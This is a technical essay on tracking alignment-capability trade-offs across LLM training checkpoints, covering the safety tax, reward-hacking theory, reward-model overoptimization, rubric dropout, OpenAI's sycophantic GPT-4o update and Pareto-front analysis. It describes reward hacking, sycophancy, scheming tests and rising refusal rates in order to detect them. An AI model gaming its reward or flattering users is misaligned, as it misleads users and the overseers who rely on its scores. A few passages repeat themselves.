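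*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further than Huang and colleagues by defining the safety tax as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause. It also notes that a slight loss remains even with methods designed to reduce it. The definition should leave open whether the loss is inevitable, since that is an empirical question.

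### Trait training with a control

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found large gains in alignment with no measured loss of capability. The study compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same compute. One used OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data, and the other used the same mix with 5% replaced by realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

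On new conversations testing seven of these traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the control 0.406. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, with an average improvement of 9.1 points. It did significantly worse on three of the other nine, and the remaining six showed no significant difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the three, so readers can't tell whether the model lost something important.

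They also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This control shows that the gains came from the reward and not merely from seeing the conversations.

The capability results, at the end of training, were:

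| Test | Control | Trait-trained | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

This is strong evidence against a loss of science or software ability. The evidence is weaker for instruction following, where the interval includes a loss of 3.5 points. The table also doesn't show whether any of these abilities peaked earlier in the run.

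One drawback was an increase in refusals. In everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations. The increase is small in absolute terms, but the new rate is nearly double the control's. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, though some of those refusals were probably appropriate.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on prompts that both models answered. The trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But on a test of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, the score on these prompts rose only from 0.549 to 0.551. Refusals rose from 27.3% to 37.4% on the same test, so they probably account for much of the improvement there.

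OpenAI found no capability tax, while Huang and colleagues found a large one. The two studies differ in their models, data, training methods and baselines, so no single explanation is certain. I think the mix of data is probably the most important difference, because 95% of OpenAI's training continued to exercise other abilities, while Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone. InstructGPT's partial recovery after Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text also supports this explanation.

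### What an average can hide

An average improvement of 9.1 points over 53 evaluations is weak evidence about any one of them. If one trait had fallen by 20 points instead of staying the same, the average would have been only 0.4 points lower. The average also depends on which evaluations are included. Scores improved by an average of 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used data from real user traffic, so they must have improved by an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. An exchange rate based on the overall average would make the alignment gain look about two and a half times as large as it was on real traffic.

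Averaging alignment scores is safer when the scores move together, but they may not. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment evaluations across 13 finished OpenAI models. Petrova and Burden's figure of 0.54 would make an average look much more trustworthy, but it came from one judge scoring every behaviour.

Training can also reduce some abilities more than others. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one model lost less than 1% on six datasets after training, but that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, declined noticeably. An average loss of 1 point over six tests could come from a 6-point loss on one test and no change on the others.

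Looking at every score separately can produce false alarms. If nothing had changed on 53 evaluations, ordinary 95% intervals would still show a decline on one or two by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. The correction also makes a real decline in a single trait easier to miss.

Before the run, a developer can therefore pick the few traits and abilities that matter most and set the largest acceptable loss for each. These are tested separately, and the correction applies to the rest. Each one passes if the interval for its score rules out a loss larger than the limit. With a limit of 2 points, OpenAI's model would pass on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro. It would need more test questions on instruction following, even though its measured score there went up.

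## Comparing the rewarded score with held-out scores during a run

A developer who has set limits on how far each held-out score may fall can check them at every checkpoint instead of waiting for the final model. It helps to compare each held-out score with the proxy score, which training raises directly. In the best-documented kind of divergence, both scores rise at first, then the held-out score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

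Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* why the rewarded and held-out scores agree early on. At first, the model's answers resemble the ones the reward model learned from, so answers with high rewards are usually good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers. The reward model saw few of these, so its scores for them can be badly wrong.

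### A correlation that fails under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking formally in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the starting model's behaviour. For a language model, this correlation is across individual answers, not across checkpoints. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the model with a lower true reward than it started with.

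In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But after the self-driving cars were trained on speed, one of them stopped permanently on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived.

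Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in the true reward:

(T − T₀)/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(P − P₀)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

- T₀ and T are the average true rewards of the starting model and the trained model.
- P₀ and P are their average proxy rewards.
- σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards across the starting model's answers.
- χ² measures drift. For each answer from the trained model, divide its probability under that model by its probability under the starting model. χ² is the average of these ratios, minus one.

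The theorem assumes that the trained model never gives an answer that the starting model could not have given. The first term in the brackets is the gain in the proxy, and the second is a deduction for drift. With a perfect proxy, r is 1 and the deduction is zero.

Here is an exact example with a single prompt and no language model. Half of the starting model's answers are honest, and the reward model gives each a score of 1. Another 49% are dishonest and get 0. The remaining 1% are dishonest but include an impressive invented citation, and get 4. The true reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. Across the starting model's answers, the two rewards correlate at 0.76.

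*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies how behaviour changes using the known ideal solution to RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β. This solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

| 1/β | Average proxy reward | Honest answers | χ² | Guaranteed change in honesty (points) | Actual change (points) |
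|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 59.4% | 0.24 | +7.8 | +9.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 60.6% | 0.89 | +9.6 | +10.6 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 56.7% | 4.93 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 10.9% | 75.9 | −40.6 | −39.1 |

In the second row, the proxy has gained 0.439 standard deviations and the deduction for drift is 0.321. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain in honesty of (0.439 − 0.321)/0.758 = 0.156 standard deviations, which is 7.8 points because one standard deviation of honesty is 50 points here.

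Slightly stronger optimisation makes answers more common if their reward is above the current average and rarer if it is below. Honest answers get a reward of 1, so they become more common until the average reaches 1 and rarer after that. By the fourth row, the correlation between the two rewards has fallen from 0.76 to −0.39, though the reward model hasn't changed.

Only the last row counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because honesty in the previous row is still above its starting level. The best earlier checkpoint is therefore a better baseline than the starting model.

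The theorem is hard to use as an alarm on a real language model because χ² grows very quickly with answer length. If training changed each word's probabilities independently, with a χ² of only 0.05 per word, the χ² for a 200-word answer would be 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,000, and the guarantee would be far below zero.

Even so, the theorem suggests penalising drift, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that this helped. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, the median of five runs. Training with a χ² penalty instead raised it to 16.94, and the usual RLHF penalty raised it to 16.81.

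These figures come from finished models and use the best strength for each penalty. A χ² penalty one-tenth as strong gave only 9.20, and a developer without access to the true reward could easily have chosen it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also points out that the method trains against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation.

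### When the second score measures another trait

The theorem's proof relies only on the correlation between the two rewards and a standard inequality, not on the second reward being what the developer really wants. The theorem would therefore also apply if the proxy were a helpfulness reward and the second score measured honesty, as long as the two correlate positively across the starting model's answers.

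The same reasoning gives a range that also covers zero and negative correlations. If g is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the change in the other trait, also in standard deviations, lies within

r × g ± √((1 − r²) × (χ² − g²))

Suppose helpfulness reward and honesty initially correlate at 0.6. At an early checkpoint with g = 0.45 and χ² = 0.25, the change in honesty must lie between 0.10 and 0.44, so honesty must have risen. At a later checkpoint with g = 0.9 and χ² = 4, the proxy gain has doubled, but the change in honesty could be anywhere from −0.89 to 1.97, so the initial correlation no longer determines whether honesty rose or fell.

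A drop in a held-out honesty score means something different from a drop in the true reward. If the true reward falls, training has failed by the developer's own standard. When honesty falls while helpfulness really improves, the two traits are trading off, and the developer has to decide whether the exchange is acceptable. There is also less reason to expect a high correlation between the helpfulness reward and honesty, since nobody designed the reward to track honesty.

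Shapira and colleagues derive the exact change in any behaviour under the ideal solution. For each prompt, it is the covariance between the behaviour and e^(reward/β) across the starting model's answers, divided by the average of e^(reward/β). When optimisation is weak, this is roughly

change in behaviour ≈ covariance of behaviour and reward / β

In the example above, the covariance is 0.23. The approximation predicts that honesty will rise by 11.5 points at 1/β = 0.5, where it actually rises by 9.4. At 1/β = 2, the approximation predicts a rise of 46 points, but honesty falls by 39. The change in honesty depends on the average rewards of honest and dishonest answers when optimisation is weak, but on the very highest rewards when it is strong, so rare answers can reverse the trend.

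A developer can estimate the covariance between reward and honesty before training by sampling several answers to each prompt and scoring each answer on both. The developer should compare answers to the same prompt, so that easy prompts don't inflate the correlation. In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues found that the difference in reward between agreeing with the user and correcting them predicted whether sycophancy increased or decreased.

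### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real human preferences throughout optimisation would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as a "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

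The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the points on each curve come from successive stages of a run. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The model writes n answers, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

They measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio that χ² uses. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

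best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The score starts at 0. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where d = 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20.

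The gold-score curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the best-of-n example, the gold score is 1.20 at both d = 2 and d = 3, which correspond to choosing from about 150 and 22,000 answers. A noisy held-out score would therefore locate the peak only roughly, and would show a clear decline only some way past it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

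A widening gap between the proxy and gold scores doesn't by itself show that they have begun to trade off. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score rises by half a point on average for every point the proxy rises. The gap keeps growing even though the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

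They also found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and had an effect similar to stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalised models did much better than unpenalised ones, but an early checkpoint from the unpenalised run might have done well too.

### A recent run with two judges

The gold standard in those experiments was another reward model, and the language models are now old. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in current training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. The reward was the share of criteria, weighted by importance, that a cheap judge model, GPT-4o mini, decided the answer met.

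In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and evaluated it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 other medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. The training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. That score then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

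Both scores come from questions outside the training set, but only the stronger judge's scores showed the decline. If the developer had tested on new questions but kept the training judge, the model would have seemed to improve throughout.

The remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then doesn't earn a reward every time. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter model, in percent:

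| Questions | Criteria removed | Peak, stronger judge | Average over steps 400–600, stronger judge | Training reward over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 97.8 |
| Medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 96.3 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

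The decline on science questions was much steeper. Without dropout, the score peaked near step 200 and fell by 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. With half the criteria removed, it fell by 16.4 points and finished near 53%.

Dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Saving the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than either dropout run gave late in training. More dropout didn't always help. In medical training, removing about 60% of the criteria lowered the late average to 27.7%, slightly worse than with no dropout.

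The 3-point medical decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is measured from the highest of about 30 noisy scores, which chance probably raised a little. The science decline is far too large to be explained this way. All but one combination of model size, subject and dropout rate had only one run, so the small differences between dropout rates could be due to chance.

A stronger judge can also be wrong, and a bias that grows as the answers change could produce the decline, though a fixed bias couldn't. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers. Late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run without dropout, every late answer reached the length limit. These findings make it much more likely that quality really fell.

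### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A held-out score helps only if it covers the trait that gets worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that left ChatGPT's GPT-4o model clearly more sycophantic than before. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone before the release, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term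 feedback.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

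The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users like being agreed with, both the reward and the trial result will improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. The trial wasn't used in training, but it had the same weakness as the reward, much like the training judge's score on new medical questions.

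Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no scores for successive checkpoints, so we can't tell from this episode when sycophancy began to rise or how much each change contributed.

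### Plotting the scores

Before the run, the developer can sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model and score them with the reward model. The highest-scoring answers are worth reading because strong optimisation will make answers like them more common. If they include flattery or invented citations, the developer needs a held-out score for that behaviour.

At each evaluation, the checkpoint writes new answers to a fixed set of prompts outside the training data. The developer then records four things:

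- the proxy score, from the reward model or judge used in training
- a held-out score for the same quality, from people or a different kind of judge
- held-out scores for the other traits
- the KL divergence from the starting model

The estimated KL divergence is the average, over the checkpoint's answers, of each answer's log-probability under the checkpoint minus its log-probability under the starting model. For example, an answer with a log-probability of −120 under the checkpoint and −138 under the starting model has a difference of 18.

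Most charts show scores against training steps, but a step can change the model a lot or very little. In this invented run, the developer lowers the learning rate after step 400:

| Step | Distance (√KL) | Proxy score | Held-out score | Held-out points per proxy point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 40.0 | |
| 200 | 2.0 | 60 | 46.0 | +0.6 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 70 | 52.0 | +0.6 |
| 600 | 4.4 | 72 | 53.2 | +0.6 |
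| 800 | 4.8 | 74 | 54.4 | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 76 | 53.4 | −0.5 |

If the held-out score is plotted against training steps, the slowdown after step 400 stands out and the last drop looks minor. If it is plotted against the proxy score, the points lie on a straight line until step 800 and then turn down. This shows that during the slowdown both scores were rising more slowly, but in the same proportion as before. The exchange rates in the last column are noisy, so in a real run a single negative value would be weak evidence of a trade-off.

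Plotting the gold score against the proxy score also helps when comparing training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar result, but the two methods look much more alike on this plot. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

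Distance is more useful to plot against when the proxy is close to its maximum. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training reward averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, so plotting against reward would show much of the decline as a nearly vertical line. Plotting against distance would spread those checkpoints out, as long as the model was still drifting. If the developer replaces the reward model during the run, they need to rescore the saved checkpoints, as with any change of judge.

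When honesty falls as the helpfulness reward rises, a held-out helpfulness score can help identify the cause. If that score is also rising, this suggests a real trade-off between the two traits. If it is flat or falling, this suggests that the reward is no longer a good proxy for helpfulness.

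## Tracking the Pareto front across checkpoints

When held-out scores show helpfulness rising and another trait falling, the developer needs to know how much the other trait falls for each point of helpfulness gained, and whether an earlier checkpoint had a better balance. A plot of the checkpoints, with one trait on each axis, shows both. But the plot covers only one run, and a different run might have reached better scores on both traits.

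### A worked example

Take an invented run with five checkpoints, scored on helpfulness and refusal accuracy. The developer:

1. plots each checkpoint as a point
2. marks the undominated ones, for which no other checkpoint is at least as good on both traits and better on one
3. calculates the exchange rate between each checkpoint and the next
4. calculates the hypervolume, which for two traits is the area that the checkpoints dominate above a fixed reference point, here (50, 60)

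| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Refusal accuracy | Undominated after E | Refusal points lost per helpfulness point gained | Hypervolume so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | no | | 100 |
| B | 68 | 78 | no | no loss | 324 |
| C | 74 | 82 | yes | no loss | 528 |
| D | 78 | 80 | yes | 0.5 | 608 |
| E | 80 | 74 | yes | 3 | 636 |

Checkpoint A dominates a rectangle 60 − 50 = 10 points wide and 70 − 60 = 10 points high, so its hypervolume is 100. B's rectangle contains A's, and C's contains both, so the hypervolume at C is the area of C's rectangle, 24 × 22 = 528. D adds a strip 4 helpfulness points wide and 20 points high, which has an area of 80. E adds another strip of 2 × 14 = 28.

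The trade-off starts after C, but hypervolume rises at every checkpoint. It can never fall, because a new checkpoint doesn't remove any area that earlier ones dominate. Its growth does slow down, but slower growth doesn't reliably indicate a trade-off. If the run had gone from C to (75, 83), one point better on both traits, hypervolume would have risen by only 47, compared with 80 for the trade-off from C to D.

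Lu and colleagues used hypervolume during training, multiplying the reward by up to two when a new checkpoint increased it. This bonus makes sense for extending the front, but a checkpoint can get it even if it improves one trait and worsens another.

A better warning sign is that a new checkpoint fails to dominate the one before it. B dominates A and C dominates B, but D doesn't dominate C. The exchange rates then show how quickly the trade-off worsens. From C to D, refusal accuracy falls by half a point for each point of helpfulness gained, and from D to E it falls by three points. If the next checkpoint scored (79, 73), the hypervolume would stay at 636 even though both traits had fallen.

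### Choosing the reference point

Suppose the developer wants to keep the single checkpoint with the largest hypervolume of its own. The reference point decides which one that is:

| Reference point | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 60) | 528 | 560 | 420 |
| (50, 72) | 240 | 224 | 60 |
| (76, 60) | 0 | 40 | 56 |

C gets zero in the last row because its helpfulness is below the reference value. Moving the reference point can also reverse the ranking of whole fronts. In an example from *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), one set of solutions loses to another by 11 to 19 but wins by 96 to 94 when the reference point is further away. The paper also reports that researchers have no agreed way to set the point when the decision maker has no clear preference.

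*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a common rule that puts the reference point 10% of the range below the worst observed score on each objective. This is awkward during a run because each checkpoint that sets a new high or low moves the reference point and changes every earlier hypervolume. I think the developer should instead fix the point before the run, at the lowest score they would accept on each trait. A checkpoint that scores below either limit then adds nothing to the hypervolume.

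The developer can also repeat the hypervolume calculation with several reference points. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) did this for classifiers on four datasets. The rankings by hypervolume stayed the same on two datasets and changed slightly on the other two.

### Dominance with noisy scores

Noise can easily create an apparent trade-off. If two checkpoints are equally good and the errors in their two scores are independent, then half the time each will score higher on one trait, which looks like a trade-off. The rest of the time, one checkpoint will appear to dominate. Under the same assumption, five copies of the same model would have 2.3 undominated points on average.

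Real improvement in both traits can also look like a trade-off. Suppose both traits truly improve by 1 point and each measured change has a standard error of 1.4 points, as in the earlier paired example. About 36% of the time, one measured score will rise and the other will fall.

With the same standard error, chance could explain the 2-point loss from C to D, but not the 6-point loss from D to E. A cautious developer would therefore confirm the trade-off only at E, one checkpoint after it began.

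*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) describes three errors that noise can cause. A dominated solution may appear to be on the front, an undominated one may appear to be off it, and a person choosing from the noisy scores may pick the wrong solution. In a small simulation with more noise, a standard measure of front quality appeared to improve from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), but the true quality of the solutions a person would pick from those scores worsened slightly, from 13.0 to 13.4.

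Hypervolume should have the same problem because it is calculated from the highest scores, though Branke didn't test it. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores are equally noisy, the highest score is on average about 1.2 standard errors too high. Hypervolume will therefore tend to rise as checkpoints are added, even if the model has stopped changing. Rescoring the undominated checkpoints on new questions removes most of this bias.

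Some methods calculate the probability that one solution truly dominates another. According to *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014), several of them assume a known type of noise, which is highly unrealistic in practice. A developer who has kept the result for every question can avoid this assumption by resampling. They draw a random set of questions with replacement, recalculate all the scores, check which checkpoints dominate which, and repeat a thousand times. In the example, D would dominate C in roughly 8% of the draws, so the trade-off between them is likely but not certain. Resampling questions doesn't account for short-lived fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints, which have to be averaged out.

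### Why almost nothing dominates when there are many traits

Dominance gets rarer with every trait that the developer adds. If m traits are independent and there are no ties, the chance that either of two random checkpoints dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)^m = 1/2^(m−1)

If k traits vary independently, the probability that one of two random checkpoints dominates the other is 1/2^(k−1), which is 1/2 for two traits and 1/64 for seven. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula and reports the share of solutions that were undominated in simulated problems. It was less than 5% with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with 20.

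Early in a run, the latest checkpoint may still dominate all the others, because dominance is more likely when traits improve together. But it can't dominate a checkpoint that does better on even one trait. For example, OpenAI's trait-trained model did significantly worse than its control on three of the 53 evaluations, so it didn't dominate the control.

With 20 traits, a poor checkpoint could be on the Pareto front because of one lucky score. It's therefore better to choose two or three traits for the front before the run and set a separate limit on how far each of the others may decline.

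A metric at its ceiling causes the opposite problem. In some of Lu and colleagues' plots, the front shrank to a single point because clarity had reached its maximum in nearly every checkpoint, even though the traits may still conflict.

### The path of one run and the front

In the run from A to E, refusal accuracy fell by 6 points as helpfulness rose by its last 2. This loss may have been avoidable, because further training might still have improved both traits, as in the toy example with round hills. The front among one run's checkpoints is therefore only a lower bound on what training can reach.

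Lu and colleagues' results show how far below the reachable front a run can be. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with either fixed or changing objective weights, and drew the fronts from checkpoints saved during training. With fixed weights that favoured accuracy, the undominated checkpoints averaged 83.6% accuracy and 831 tokens per answer. Changing the weights during training gave the same average accuracy with clearer answers that averaged 650 tokens. Someone who saw only the fixed-weight run would have overestimated how long answers had to be to reach that accuracy.

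To estimate the front, a developer can train several runs from the same starting checkpoint with different weights on the traits, then mark the undominated models across all runs. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) notes that the true front is unknown and approximates it with the undominated results across all methods tested. It also warns that public chat models have usually already had safety or helpfulness training, which can distort analysis of the trade-off.

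The weights have a direct connection to the exchange rate. At the optimum of a weighted sum on a smooth front, a tiny move along the front doesn't change the sum, so

points of refusal accuracy lost per point of helpfulness gained = helpfulness weight / refusal weight

If the developer weights the two traits equally on the same scale, training should stop near the point where the exchange rate is 1. In the example, the two scores add up to 156 at C, 158 at D and 154 at E, so by that weighting the model got worse from D to E. If the training reward still rose between those checkpoints, the proxy scores have probably stopped tracking the held-out ones.

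Evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced models along the front. Where the front is almost straight, the exchange rate hardly changes, so a small change in the weights can move the model from one end of that stretch to the other. At a sharp corner, many different weights lead to the same model. *SURF* (2026) calls this a geometric sampling bias and adjusts the weights to spread the models out. A developer with a small budget can start with three runs, then add weights where the gaps between models are largest.

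### Balances that no weighting selects

Weighted sums can also miss parts of the front altogether. Suppose training could produce only these three models:

- P scores 90 for helpfulness and 60 for refusal accuracy.
- Q scores 74 for both.
- R scores 60 for helpfulness and 90 for refusal accuracy.

Suppose checkpoint P scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on refusal accuracy, Q scores 74 on both, and R scores 60 on helpfulness and 90 on refusal accuracy. None of the three dominates another. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on refusal accuracy, P's weighted score is 60 + 30w, R's is 90 − 30w and Q's is always 74. Q beats P only if w is below 0.47, and it beats R only if w is above 0.53. Q therefore never has the highest weighted score, because it lies below the straight line joining P and R, where the front bends inwards.

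*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this without a language model, on a simple game whose front is known to have this shape. Linear weighting struggled to find the solutions in the inward-bending part, while a method that learned the front directly found all but one of the solutions.

It's less clear how much this matters for average scores. A developer who answered half of all requests with P and half with R would average 75 on both traits, higher than Q's scores. But a user might get a reckless answer one day and an unnecessary refusal the next, so a developer who wants balanced behaviour on each request may still prefer Q.

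One way to find Q is to maximise one trait subject to a minimum on the others. If refusal accuracy must be at least 70, Q is the model with the highest helpfulness among those that qualify. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies this approach to language models, with adjustable thresholds for the secondary objectives. Raising the threshold step by step gives a series of models along the front, and the thresholds can be the limits the developer has already set for acceptable losses.

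### Two weight sweeps from 2026

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting both a weight sweep and scores from within each run. Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B to write good, short summaries, using five weightings of the two traits, and evaluated the models every 100 steps. With unequal weights, the two methods based on weighted sums generally improved the favoured trait and made the other worse. A third method, which adjusted conflicting gradients, improved both traits at the same weights and had the best Pareto front on both models. The trade-off in the weighted-sum runs was therefore at least partly avoidable.

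Some of the trade-off was built into the metric, which measures how strongly a model favours the better of two given summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. In 60% of the training pairs, people preferred the longer summary. The quality and conciseness scores on such a pair always add up to 1, so a quality score of 0.7 means a conciseness score of 0.3. Both averages can therefore rise together only through the other 40% of pairs, where people preferred the shorter summary.

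If the test pairs have the same mix, the two averages can't add up to more than

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

A model with a perfect conciseness score could then score at most 0.4 for quality, whatever the training method. This limit comes from the data and the metric. It doesn't apply to summaries the model writes itself, which could be both shorter and better than either example.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained the older LLaMA-2-7B separately for each of eleven weightings, which took 102 GPU hours in total. Their own method, which trains one model to follow weights written in the prompt, took 9 hours and produced fronts that were as good or better. So even a full set of separate runs may not reach the best available front.

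The table shows the hypervolume of their method and of Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Traits | Single model | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 9.48 ± 0.11 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 6.98 ± 0.37 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |

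The single model was clearly better on the first two pairs of traits. On the third, the difference was far smaller than the variation between seeds. Many of the weightings for that pair gave dominated models, because the two reward models scored answers almost independently and so there was little trade-off to trace. Hypervolumes can't be compared between rows, since each pair has its own scales and reference point.

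These scores come from the reward models used in training, so they may make the fronts look better than they are. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with other reward models, their method stayed ahead, but the front of another method, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. Developers should therefore draw the front using scores from reward models that were not used in training.

A sweep can also vary the mix of training data instead of the weights. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varied the share of general data in safety training for a small Portuguese model. As the share rose from 10% to 50%, refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but at 60% they rose to 11.8%. Each test had only 34 questions, so that last rise amounts to two extra refusals. A sweep needs as many test questions per model as a comparison between checkpoints does.

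### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Both sweeps examined the text that models write. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It uses the ToolEmu benchmark, which has 144 tasks with simulated tools. A judge model scores safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Most requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of medicine without giving the amount. An agent that guesses the dose can score 3 for helpfulness but only 1 for safety.

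Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, helpfulness alone, one and then the other (in both orders), and both at once. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the judge that scored a trained model was never the one that had labelled its training data.
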